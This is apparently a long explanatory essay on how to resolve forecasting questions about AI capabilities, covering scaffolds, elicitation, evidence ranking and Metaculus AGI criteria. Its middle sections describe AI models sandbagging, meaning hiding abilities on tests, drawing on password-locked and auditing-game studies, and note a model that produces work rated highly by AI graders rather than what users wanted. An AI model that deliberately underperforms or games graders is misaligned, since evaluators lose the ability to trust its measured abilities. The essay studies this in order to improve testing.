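**Tools and scaffolds** show what a model can do in combination with other software. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a research scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and says it would be unfair to compare them with human scores because its human testers didn't have a scratch pad. A bad scaffold can also hide an ability, as GPT-5.6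 Sol's lost reasoning shows.

Giving a model more computing time can show whether a low score came from too little reasoning. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent with medium reasoning and 62.7 percent with the maximum. On the adapted set-up, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning setting, so it had little left to gain. When scores stop rising, this shows only that more time doesn't help with that set-up.

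Extra compute can also make a new scaffold look better than it is. Revising a scaffold over many attempts gives the model more tries as well as better software. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing an evolving scaffold with a fixed one, and finds clear benefits from the revisions themselves on ARC-AGI-3.

**Selecting among attempts** shows whether a system can find a good answer and recognize it. A common method is to submit the answer that appears most often. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If it makes eleven independent attempts at each question and submits the majority answer, it will be right about 75 percent of the time. But if it is right only 40 percent of the time, voting reduces that to about 25 percent.

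**Fine-tuning** can restore an ability that other methods miss. Researchers usually study this by hiding an ability on purpose and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

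On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the capability. On a multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations but could recognize good answers, rewarding the model for those answers still often worked. They caution that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model could do with tools, or after a much larger training run that teaches it something new.

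*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it got two right.

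Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while demonstrations from other tasks didn't help. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability. This is a serious problem for someone trying to catch a dishonest model, but it matters less to a resolver who wants to know how well the model can do and whose criteria allow fine-tuning.

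Fine-tuning may not remain the only reliable way to recover a hidden ability. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a 2025 comparison recommended fine-tuning after attempts to edit a model's internal activity had failed. The new paper reports an editing method that works as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that these models are easy to unlock, so success with them is weak evidence about more capable models. A resolver can conclude that testers should try fine-tuning where the criteria and their access allow it, but not that it will always reveal a hidden ability.

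### When help adds a capability

All of these methods can go too far and do the work for the model. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary and then test it on single words.

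This line is harder to draw for a large scaffold, but a resolver can ask whether the same set-up, fixed in advance, would work on new tasks. If it would, the set-up probably gives the model a fair chance to use a general ability. If the gain disappears, the set-up probably contained something specific to the original tasks. The new tasks should come from the forecasting question's full range, because otherwise a scaffold built for one narrow type of task could pass.

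ARC Prize tried something similar before launching its benchmark. It hired researchers to build scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game outside the original three, a scaffold from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the model scored 0 percent with or without the scaffold.

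The scaffold apparently helped a great deal in one game that wasn't used for practice, so these two results don't fully support ARC Prize's conclusion that performance with such scaffolds doesn't carry over to unseen games. It's fairer to conclude that the scaffold revealed an ability to play some of the games and not others, so a resolver shouldn't generalize from the game with the best result.

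The dictionary would pass this test, because someone could choose it in advance and it would work on new words, even though it supplies the answers. If the question is about a whole system, that help can count as part of the system's ability. If the question is about the model alone, testers also need to run a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the score hardly falls, most of it came from the scaffold.

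The memory features for ARC-AGI-3 pass both checks. They weren't made for the benchmark, and they work on private games. They also don't play the games for the model, since even with them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public set.

### How Gemini finished Pokémon twice

Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* raised the same issue. A large language model had to finish one of the main Pokémon games by collecting every gym badge and beating the final opponents. It could make any number of attempts and use custom prompts and knowledge files, but it couldn't have special training on video games. The scaffold could provide only "minimal non-LLM programmatic assistance." Anthropic's Claude was already playing Pokémon with a tool that found routes for it. The question's author called this a little bit cheating and said that assistance about twice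 as bad might not count.

Developers could make general improvements during a game but couldn't help the model with a particular obstacle. The author's test was that the model should afterwards be able to play from beginning to end without further changes.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in early May 2025. A trader pointed out that the scaffold had changed substantially during the run. One change let Gemini call a second copy of itself, with a prompt written for the boulder puzzles in one part of the game. The question's author agreed that this was "significantly over the boundary" and did not count the run. The run showed what Gemini could do when a developer watched for obstacles and built ways around them.

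A new run then started with the improved scaffold. The author said it would count if nobody added more help and the developer stepped in only when a limitation of the software left Gemini completely stuck. The copy that solved boulder puzzles was now acceptable because it was there from the start and a language model was still making the decisions. The author said an ordinary program for solving the puzzles would have been treated differently. Traders also discussed two small repairs to the software. One made Gemini wait for a moving character instead of bumping into it, and the other corrected an error about which tiles it could cross.

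The map was more controversial. The scaffold recorded every tile Gemini had seen and showed which ones it could reach. One critic said this was more like 100 times as much help as Claude's tool, and that no model at the time could have crossed the Safari Zone, where steps are limited, without such a map. Others considered it an allowed knowledge file because it filled in only as Gemini explored. The author accepted the set-up but described it as "on the edge." When Gemini finished the game again, the author checked that nobody had changed the scaffold further and resolved the question Yes on June 10.

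The ruling was fair, especially since the author had told traders during the run that it would count. But the developer had built the scaffold on the same game, with the same boulder puzzles, so the second run showed only that Gemini could finish *Pokémon Blue* with this help. To find out whether it could play Pokémon games in general, someone would have had to run the unchanged scaffold on a game with different maps.

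The question's writer thought Pokémon had already lost its value for comparing models because people were optimizing for it. The argument about the map has since become less important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only scaffold.

### Scoring the attempts and publishing the records

The organizer should decide how many scored runs to make and report all of them, because even an unchanged system scores differently from run to run. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one frozen scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, and its scores had a standard deviation of about four points. Suppose a system with that much variation averages 68 percent, and a question requires 70. If its scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has about a 31 percent chance of passing, and the best of five runs has about an 84 percent chance. A developer who reports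 only the best run could get the question resolved Yes for a system that usually falls short.

Blind grading matters because people tend to find what they expect. After Taylor and colleagues learned which models were sandbagging, they tried several more detection methods. Some looked promising, but the team didn't count this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the blind game. For COBOL translations, automatic checks can do most of the grading. If people also judge the code, the organizer can mix in translations by human programmers as a baseline, as METR did with human-written fixes.

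An AI grader can give scores that are much too high, as one did on the Remote Labor Index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

Transcripts let other people find mistakes that don't show up in a score. ARC Prize examined 160 game replays and records of the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, then published its analysis package. OpenAI says this work inspired it to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where it noticed the lost reasoning. A full record of moves also makes the score easy to check. Lehmann and Vahdati replayed theirs on their own computers and through ARC Prize's official service to make sure the results agreed.

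Published studies often omit even basic details about their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full reported when the tests took place. Among the full papers on reasoning models, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was turned on. Yet about half of the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general.

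The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate relies partly on guesses about when the tests took place. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

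Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. But a resolver who reads that "AI" failed at a task needs to check which system failed, and when. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for future papers. A question writer can require that a test's report state the model version, date, reasoning setting, tools and number of attempts.

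### Ranking the evidence

Resolvers often have to rely on tests they didn't run, and a developer's claim about a test can be accurate but omit an important condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score," in a sentence that doesn't mention the set-up. ARC Prize confirmed the score in its own tests and specified the set-up.

Videos are weaker evidence because the publisher chooses what to show. OpenAI's article about GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a sped-up video of the model solving all six levels of a game. The model scored 38.3 percent across the public games, so a viewer who saw only the video would have expected a much higher score.

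Success at similar tasks is even weaker evidence. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20 percent. But it only tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles.

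The ranking below assumes that the criteria don't specify which evidence counts. It also assumes that each item is a good example of its kind, since a developer's careful report can be worth more than a careless replication.

| Rank | Evidence | Main remaining doubt | Use in a ruling on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent replication: another team repeats the result with the same frozen set-up, preferably on new tasks | Both tests may share a flaw, such as a weak check | Normally enough for Yes |
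| 2 | Supervised demonstration: outsiders control the tasks and watch the whole run | One run may be lucky | Enough for Yes if it includes enough tasks to show reliability |
| 3 | Developer's report with full transcripts | The developer chose which runs to publish | Can support Yes if outsiders check the work and the number of attempts is clear |
| 4 | Bare developer claim | Set-up, attempts and human help may be unknown | Ask for records before ruling |
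| 5 | Selected video | Failures and editing are invisible | Shows at most that one attempt succeeded |
| 6 | Extrapolation from similar tasks | The ability may not carry over | A reason to run a test |

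## Deciding when no test has been run or every test has failed

All the evidence in that ranking depends on a success, or a claim of one. By the deadline a resolver may have neither, because nobody has run a test or every system tested has failed. Some criteria settle this in advance. The rewritten COBOL question, for instance, resolves No if no qualifying test appears in time. But if the criteria require only that a system "is able" to do something, the resolver has to decide how much weight to give the lack of tests or the failures.

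### What silence is worth

A lack of reported successes is evidence against a capability only if someone would probably have demonstrated the capability had the model possessed it. Millions of people can try a popular chatbot on a crossword within a day of its release, and many would post a surprising result. If nobody has reported a solved crossword after a month, the model probably can't do crosswords. This reasoning doesn't apply to translating two million lines of COBOL, because a test of ten programs might cost $1 million in computing and interest only a few banks.

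Let p be the resolver's probability that a capable system exists, before considering that they have heard of no demonstration. Let d be the chance that the resolver would have heard of a demonstration by now if such a system existed. Assuming nobody fakes a demonstration, the probability after hearing of none is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. If p is 50 percent and d is 90 percent, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9 percent. If d is instead 10 percent, it is 0.45 / 0.95, or 47 percent, barely below the original 50 percent.

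| Chance that someone would have demonstrated a capable system | Estimate after silence, starting from 50% | Estimate after silence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 89% |

Estimating d is the hard part, and it helps to split it into steps. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone tries, a 90 percent chance that they get a capable system to perform, and a 70 percent chance that they publish before the deadline, d is about 0.5. It is lower if the resolver might overlook the result in an appendix to a developer's long report.

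The value of d also rises with time. If each month brings a 20 percent chance that someone demonstrates a capable system, d is 36 percent after two months and 93 percent after a year. Two months without a demonstration would lower a 50 percent estimate to 39 percent, and a year without one would lower it to 6 percent. This is a problem for questions with a deadline, because the newest systems are the most likely to have the capability and people have had the least time to test them.

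Resolvers should also consider what a developer usually publishes. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark on 80 percent of its new models, whatever their ability, and publishes only the good results. It then publishes no result for 20 percent of capable models and for all incapable ones, so a missing result lowers a 50 percent estimate that a model is capable to 17 percent. If the developer published every result, a missing one would mean only that it hadn't run the benchmark, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

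When a test is safe and takes an afternoon, running it is better than any of these calculations.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a tester makes 60 independent attempts and all of them fail. A system with a 5 percent success rate would fail 60 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly this limit. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 attempts without a success, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

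Whether a run of failures settles a question depends on how reliable the system has to be. If it must succeed 80 percent of the time, five failures in a row are close to conclusive, since a system that good would fail every attempt in only about one in 3,000 sets of five (0.2⁵). But 60 failures leave the question open if a single success is enough. A system with a 2 percent success rate has a 30 percent chance of failing 60 times in a row, and an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts.

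The attempts also have to cover the right tasks and be independent. Sixty runs on one COBOL program show little about other programs, and 60 runs with the same broken compiler are closer to one failure than to 60 separate ones.

A resolver can include the risk of failed elicitation when estimating the chance that a system is capable. Suppose the starting estimate is 50 percent and a capable system would succeed in 10 percent of its attempts. A capable system would then fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so 20 failures lower the estimate to 11 percent (0.12 / 1.12). Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that the elicitation was too poor for even a capable system to succeed. The chance that a capable system fails all 20 attempts rises to 39 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12), and the estimate falls only to 28 percent (0.39 / 1.39).

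Further attempts with the same set-up hardly help. After 40 failures the estimate is 24 percent, and no number of failures can take it below 23 percent (0.3 / 1.3). Having a second team try 20 times with a different set-up is much more useful. If that set-up has its own 30 percent chance of being useless, unrelated to the first, another 20 failures bring the estimate down to 13 percent. In practice the two teams will probably miss some of the same things, so the right figure is somewhere between 13 and 24 percent.

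A tester can also check the set-up by giving the system an easier task that it has done before. If the system translates a 200,000-line program in the same scaffold, the compiler evidently works, and the resolver might reduce the 30 percent to 5 percent. After twenty failures on full-size programs, the estimate would then be 14 percent.

### Why failed tests set no firm upper limit

These calculations need the probability that the elicitation was useless, which nobody has a principled way to estimate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can therefore establish a lower limit on a system's capabilities but not an upper one. A success shows that the system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't rule out success with a new scaffold or more training, and testers can't try everything.

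Their main example is from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when given several. A resolver who took the first score as the most the model could do would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

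GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent case. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapted set-up, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished each level, in a study of roughly 500 members of the public. A tester with only the standard set-up might have concluded that the model was worse than people at learning unfamiliar games.

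A system may also learn a missing skill during the task, as the agent that taught itself a COBOL dialect did. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that narrowly fails every part of a task when tested on each separately could still learn enough while attempting the whole task to finish it.

They conclude that a failed test isn't, by itself, strong evidence that a system lacks a capability. This is too sweeping for most forecasting questions. Even with a large allowance for bad elicitation, 20 failures lowered the earlier estimate from 50 to 28 percent. If a question fixes the set-up, the budget and the number of attempts, the resolver only needs to judge what the system can do under those conditions, not its absolute ceiling. The argument applies in full only to questions that put no limit on effort.

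It also matters who would be using the capability. If a question is about what people could get a system to do, testers only have to be as good at elicitation as those people. If it is about what a system could do on its own, Barnett and Thiergart point out that the system might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

### When a model may be holding back

Failures are even weaker evidence of inability if the model may be sandbagging, because they could all have the same cause. A model that deliberately fails whenever it recognizes a test will fail all 60 times if it recognizes the test each time.

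The usual way to check whether a model is holding back is to train it on the task and see whether its score jumps. Researchers disagree about how far to trust this method, even for checkable tasks, where a tester can recognize a correct result without being able to produce one. Optimists argue that training rewards success, so a model that holds back gets less reward than it could and gradually stops doing so. Experiments with password-locked and sandbagging models give this view some support, but the researchers had introduced the behavior themselves.

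Training can reward only successes that occur, so the tester has nothing to reward if the model never makes a real attempt. Human demonstrations can get the process started, but Barnett and Thiergart object that none exist for abilities beyond those of people. A model might, for example, discover kinds of security flaw that nobody has identified. They are right about demonstrations, but a tester can often confirm that a flaw is real without having been able to find it. For tasks whose results can be checked, an occasional success may therefore be enough to start training.

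People also disagree about how much training to allow. A small amount may fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging, such as badly chosen examples. A large amount may teach the model something new, so that a higher score no longer reveals a hidden ability. One proposal is to call a model capable of a task if about 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough to get it to do the task, and to allow a serious elicitation effort perhaps 1 percent of the compute used for the model's original training. At that rate, testing 1,000 abilities separately would take ten times as much compute as the original training. The hope is that intensive training on ten or so randomly chosen abilities would make the model perform as well as it can on the rest, but this wouldn't work if the model kept sandbagging on the untrained tasks.

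A resolver can account for all this when setting the allowance for poor elicitation. The allowance can be small if a model failed after extensive training on a checkable task and the same training improved its results on easier versions of the task. It should be large if testers only prompted the model, or if nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

### The question on weakly general AI

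*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a Metaculus question about when a kind of system that many people would now say exists will arrive. The question will stay open until 2200 unless a system meets its criteria first. An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a "single unified software system" to meet four criteria.

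| Criterion | What the system has to do | Main obstacle to a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person | The contest no longer runs, and ordinary chatbots say they are AIs |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% at working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | The same system has to meet the other three criteria |
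| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on an exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Developers had no reason to leave SAT exams out |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Few people have a reason to run the test |

A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," where the reader must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. "Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain how it solved an SAT problem and describe its progress in the game, and a bundle of specialized programs doesn't qualify.

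The question requires one system to meet all four criteria, which matters because people often count the criteria separately. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met in February 2026, each by a different model. Newer models can very probably do what older ones did, but that is an extrapolation.

The question can resolve without a vote if someone directly demonstrates a qualifying system, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system is able to meet the criteria. If people dispute whether a particular system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts, whom he chooses in good faith, decide by majority vote. A developer's statement can settle the question when no test has been run, since a company could vouch for its model without publishing a score. But a company gains little by certifying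 that its model meets criteria from 2020, one of which concerns a chatbot contest that no longer runs.

The continued lack of a demonstration or statement covering all four criteria is therefore weak evidence that no system can meet them. Suppose a forecaster starts with an 80 percent chance that a capable system exists and thinks such a system would have only a 20 percent chance of prompting a demonstration or statement of that kind. If none appears, the forecaster's probability that a capable system exists falls from 80 percent to about 76 percent.

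The SAT criterion is a different kind of obstacle because it depends on a model's training as well as its ability. A model that can solve Olympiad problems can presumably reach the 75th percentile in school mathematics. But a trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market, guessed that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data, and said nobody would leave them out to satisfy "some Metaculus criteria." A tester could rule out memorized answers by giving a model a newly written exam in the same style. This would serve the rule's purpose, but a model trained on 50 old exams would still violate the rule as written.

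A chatbot can be capable of imitating a person well and still fail a Turing test because of its propensities. An ordinary chatbot says it is an AI when asked, and it may answer a request for weapon instructions with a lecture that no person would give, so a judge can identify it with either question. A developer could fix this with prompts or further training, but someone has to decide to build that version. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* discusses a shorter test from 2025, in which GPT-4.5 took part in five-minute conversations. However, Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling casual judges for a few minutes may not be enough.

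### *Montezuma's Revenge*, with pauses

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, had already satisfied the original intention of the Atari game criterion. Operator couldn't see well enough to play the real game, so the tester built a simpler one with clearly recognizable objects. Operator figured out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool by itself but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished the game after the tester told it to keep pressing "up" and wait for a message.

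This is a sensible way to find out why a system fails, and it suggests that Operator's main weakness was visual perception rather than planning. But finishing one level of a simplified game with hints is much easier than getting through 24 rooms of the real one, and the criterion explicitly requires playing from visual input. A resolver who accepted the run would be judging what a different system, with better visual perception, might have done.

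In September 2026 a video showed GPT-6 Astra itself playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the game paused while the model thought. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains how such pauses worked in the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal*. An enthusiast called CozyBlaze connected Astra to a tool that froze the game until the model sent its next moves. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. The edited video, which leaves out the pauses, lasts about two hours.

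Pauses alone shouldn't disqualify a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criterion allows "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play," which most naturally refers to how much of the game the system experiences while learning it. A pause gives the model more time to think but no more experience of the game. The run wouldn't be a fair comparison with human players, who can't pause in the same way, but the criterion doesn't require a fair comparison.

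It is more important for the resolver to check what inputs the model received. In *Portal*, Astra received the position of the player's character as well as screenshots, and similar information in *Montezuma's Revenge* would violate the requirement of "just visual inputs." The resolver would also need to count the rooms, add up the hours from all practice runs and find out whether anyone gave hints. It is unclear what "learn" means for a model that may have read walkthroughs of a game from the 1980s. Even a perfect run would satisfy only one criterion.

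Metaculus hadn't resolved the question by late October 2026, though forecasters had moved their estimates much closer since June.

| Date | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI, a stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

The middle half of the October 2026 Metaculus forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029, so the start of the range had already passed. A past date is possible because the official date will be the day on which someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes years later. Taken literally, the forecast gave about a one in four chance that a system publicly described by September 23 would turn out to qualify, although some of the individual forecasts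 behind it may have been out of date.

Leaving the question open is the right decision under the 2020 criteria. The panel needs a named system to vote on, so a strong case for Yes would need someone to put one such system through the Turing test, the pronoun test and the game, and then ask the panel what to do about the SAT rule.

### The stronger question and its changing criteria

The question on general AI has harder criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. They include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The system must also do well on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and answer 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt each.

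Unrun tests are a problem for this question too. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI* noted that developers and testers hadn't run most of the best models on either MMLU or APPS. It used scores from SWE-bench Verified instead, where GPT-4 had scored 22.4 percent and OpenAI's o3 71.7 percent. Because GPT-4 had scored 22 percent on APPS, it guessed that o3 would get more than 50 percent there. A forecaster can reasonably make that guess, but a resolver couldn't use it to decide whether a model had reached 90 percent.

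The criteria have also changed. Manifold's copy requires 90 percent average accuracy on MMLU and at least 75 percent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reports that by February 2026 the Metaculus page required only the 90 percent average. Manifold promises to follow Metaculus's criteria, so a trader who relies on the copied text could reject a system that qualifies on Metaculus. Anyone resolving a linked question should compare the current wording with the wording that forecasters saw.

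The Turing test criterion requires a system that can "reliably pass," but a single demonstration is sufficient, so a model that passes 30 percent of the time could meet it by luck. This makes the criterion much easier to resolve but weakens its link with capability. The panel for the stronger question can resolve it by majority vote before any demonstration or developer's statement, whereas the panel for weakly general AI votes only when there is a dispute about a particular system.

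### Pfau's market and its counterfactual clause

Jacob Pfau wrote a counterfactual clause, a rule for the case where nobody tries, into the Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* The market allowed any amount of scaffolding.

The market would resolve Yes if an AI system outperformed the community in time. If a negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the rules implied No. If neither happened, the market would resolve to Pfau's *credence*, or personal probability, that a pre-2026 AI could beat the community's average Brier score on all of Metaculus's binary questions, given four months of one engineer's time to fine-tune and scaffold it. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

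Pfau's first fallback was less precise, mentioning only his credence that "this could be done" with an existing system and scaffolding. When a trader asked about fine-tuning, he said limited fine-tuning was fine. He then suggested that the AI should outperform the community on average for at least half of Metaculus's questions, and another trader asked what that meant. Pfau agreed that the original wording implied all questions. He later proposed the version with the engineer and gave traders a week to object.

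Traders still had to remember the clause. One who bought No commented that the task could be done in principle, but it wasn't clear it would be done in practice. That is a good reason to buy No in a market about observed action, but in Pfau's market it was partly a reason to buy Yes, because if nobody tried the task, the payout would depend on whether it could be done.

The price of a Yes share can therefore be more than twice the chance of a demonstrated win. Suppose a trader assigns a 30 percent chance to a demonstrated win, 20 percent to a negative result and 50 percent to neither, and expects Pfau's credence in that last case to be 70 percent. A Yes share that pays up to $1 is worth 65 cents to this trader (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7).

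The negative-result rule is the weakest part of the design. A single badly elicited test in November 2025 could have forced a No, while a careful test in September would have been only one piece of evidence for Pfau to weigh. The rule would have been better if it had let him weigh every negative result, using the kind of calculation given above for failures.

The clause also didn't say when the four months of work had to happen. If a company released a model in December 2025, an engineer couldn't finish the work until April 2026. The wording "a pre-2026 AI" suggests that only the model had to exist by the deadline, but someone who thought the whole system had to exist by then would give a lower probability.

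### The arguments for and against such clauses

The best reason to include a counterfactual clause is that it keeps a question about ability from becoming a question about whether anyone runs a test. In the earlier COBOL example, a forecaster saw a 70 percent chance that a capable system would exist, but a Yes share was worth only 42 cents to them because there might be no test. With a clause, the untested cases count too. Suppose nobody tests an incapable system, and the resolver's average credence that an untested system is capable would be 80 percent if it was and 20 percent if it wasn't. The share is then worth about 70 cents (0.42 + 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), which matches the forecaster's 70 percent estimate.

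It matches only because of who the resolver is. If a more skeptical resolver would give 30 and 10 percent instead, the share is worth 53 cents, even though the technology hasn't changed. Forecasters have to predict the resolver's opinion, which they can't check against a result. Traders on the "weak AGI" market had a related complaint. The market's author planned to rely on expert consensus rather than Metaculus's strict criteria, and one trader called the criteria very vague.

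Resolving a question by personal credence also creates a conflict of interest, because the resolver can decide how much each side receives. Pfau promised not to trade in his market. Without that promise, he could have profited from his own ruling, though he later half-regretted it in a comment that linked to a new research paper.

Hindsight can also distort the judgment. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how companies were selling AI forecasters with elaborate scaffolds by 2026. In June of that year, Metaculus users gave a 98 percent chance that an AI system would beat a team of professional human forecasters in a tournament before 2030. Someone judging Pfau's claim after reading this might forget that the newer products use newer models, and that an engineer working in 2025 didn't know which scaffolds would succeed.

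The fairest check is to have one engineer work with an old model for four months and then test the result on new questions. This takes far more work than writing down a probability, and it is possible only while the model is still available. But the question's writer can still include a clause that lets such a test override the resolver's opinion if someone runs it in time.

On balance, a counterfactual clause is worth including when a test is too expensive for anyone to run by the deadline and the question is really about ability. It isn't worth including when a test is cheap, because a promise to run the test would give a firmer answer. For the COBOL question, the last sentence of the criteria could become:

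> If nobody publishes a qualifying test by June 30, 2029, this question resolves to the resolver's probability that one engineer, with four months and $1 million of computing for preparation, could get a model that existed on December 31, 2028 to pass such a test. The four months may end after that date. The engineer may write prompts, tools and scaffolds and may fine-tune the model on up to 1,000 examples, but may not use methods that became public after December 31, 2028. The resolver will consider failed tests and publish the reasons for the ruling, and may not trade on this question.

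If the university in the hypothetical history had run out of money before its February test, the resolver would have had to judge from the September model's 19 successes on shorter programs. Those successes would support a fairly high probability, but not certainty, because longer programs might cause problems that shorter ones don't.

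## Judging capabilities that cannot be tested safely or shown openly

The counterfactual clause for the COBOL question covers a test that is too expensive to run. Other tests would be affordable but dangerous or illegal, and sometimes a developer has run a test but keeps the details secret. In these cases, a resolver has to rely on other evidence, such as a harmless version of the task, a developer's decision under its own safety policy, or an accident.

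### Checking whether a test is safe and feasible

Before running a test, or asking someone else to run one, a resolver should work out what would happen if the system succeeded. Having an AI system translate a COBOL program would at worst lead to a large bill, but a successful test of whether it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would produce the virus. Even a small chance of such an outcome rules out the test, because settling a forecast is worth so little by comparison.

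| | Translating COBOL | Helping a beginner make a dangerous virus | Breaking into a company's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the system succeeds | None to outsiders | Possibly an outbreak | Damage to the company and its customers |
| Legality | Needs the code owners' permission | Illegal or tightly controlled in most countries | Illegal without the network owner's consent |
| Cost | Perhaps $1 million | A laboratory and months of work | Often low |
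| Access to the model | An ordinary customer's access may be enough | Needs a version without the usual safeguards | Needs a version without the usual safeguards |
| Harmless substitute | Not needed | A virus that doesn't cause disease | A copy of the network, cut off from the internet |

Harm and legality come first because no amount of money can make a harmful or illegal test acceptable. Cost and access can change before the deadline, for example if computing gets cheaper or a developer agrees to help.

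It is easy to overlook how much a test depends on the tester's access to the model. If a public chatbot refuses to discuss viruses, its safeguards are working, but the tester has learned little about what the model knows. Usually only the developer can turn those safeguards off, and it may ask for a say in what the tester publishes. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

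A good substitute task requires the same skills as the real task but leaves out whatever makes it dangerous. The question writer should name the substitute in the resolution criteria. Otherwise, a forecaster who is about to lose can argue that the substitute was too easy or too hard.

### A harmless virus in place of a dangerous one

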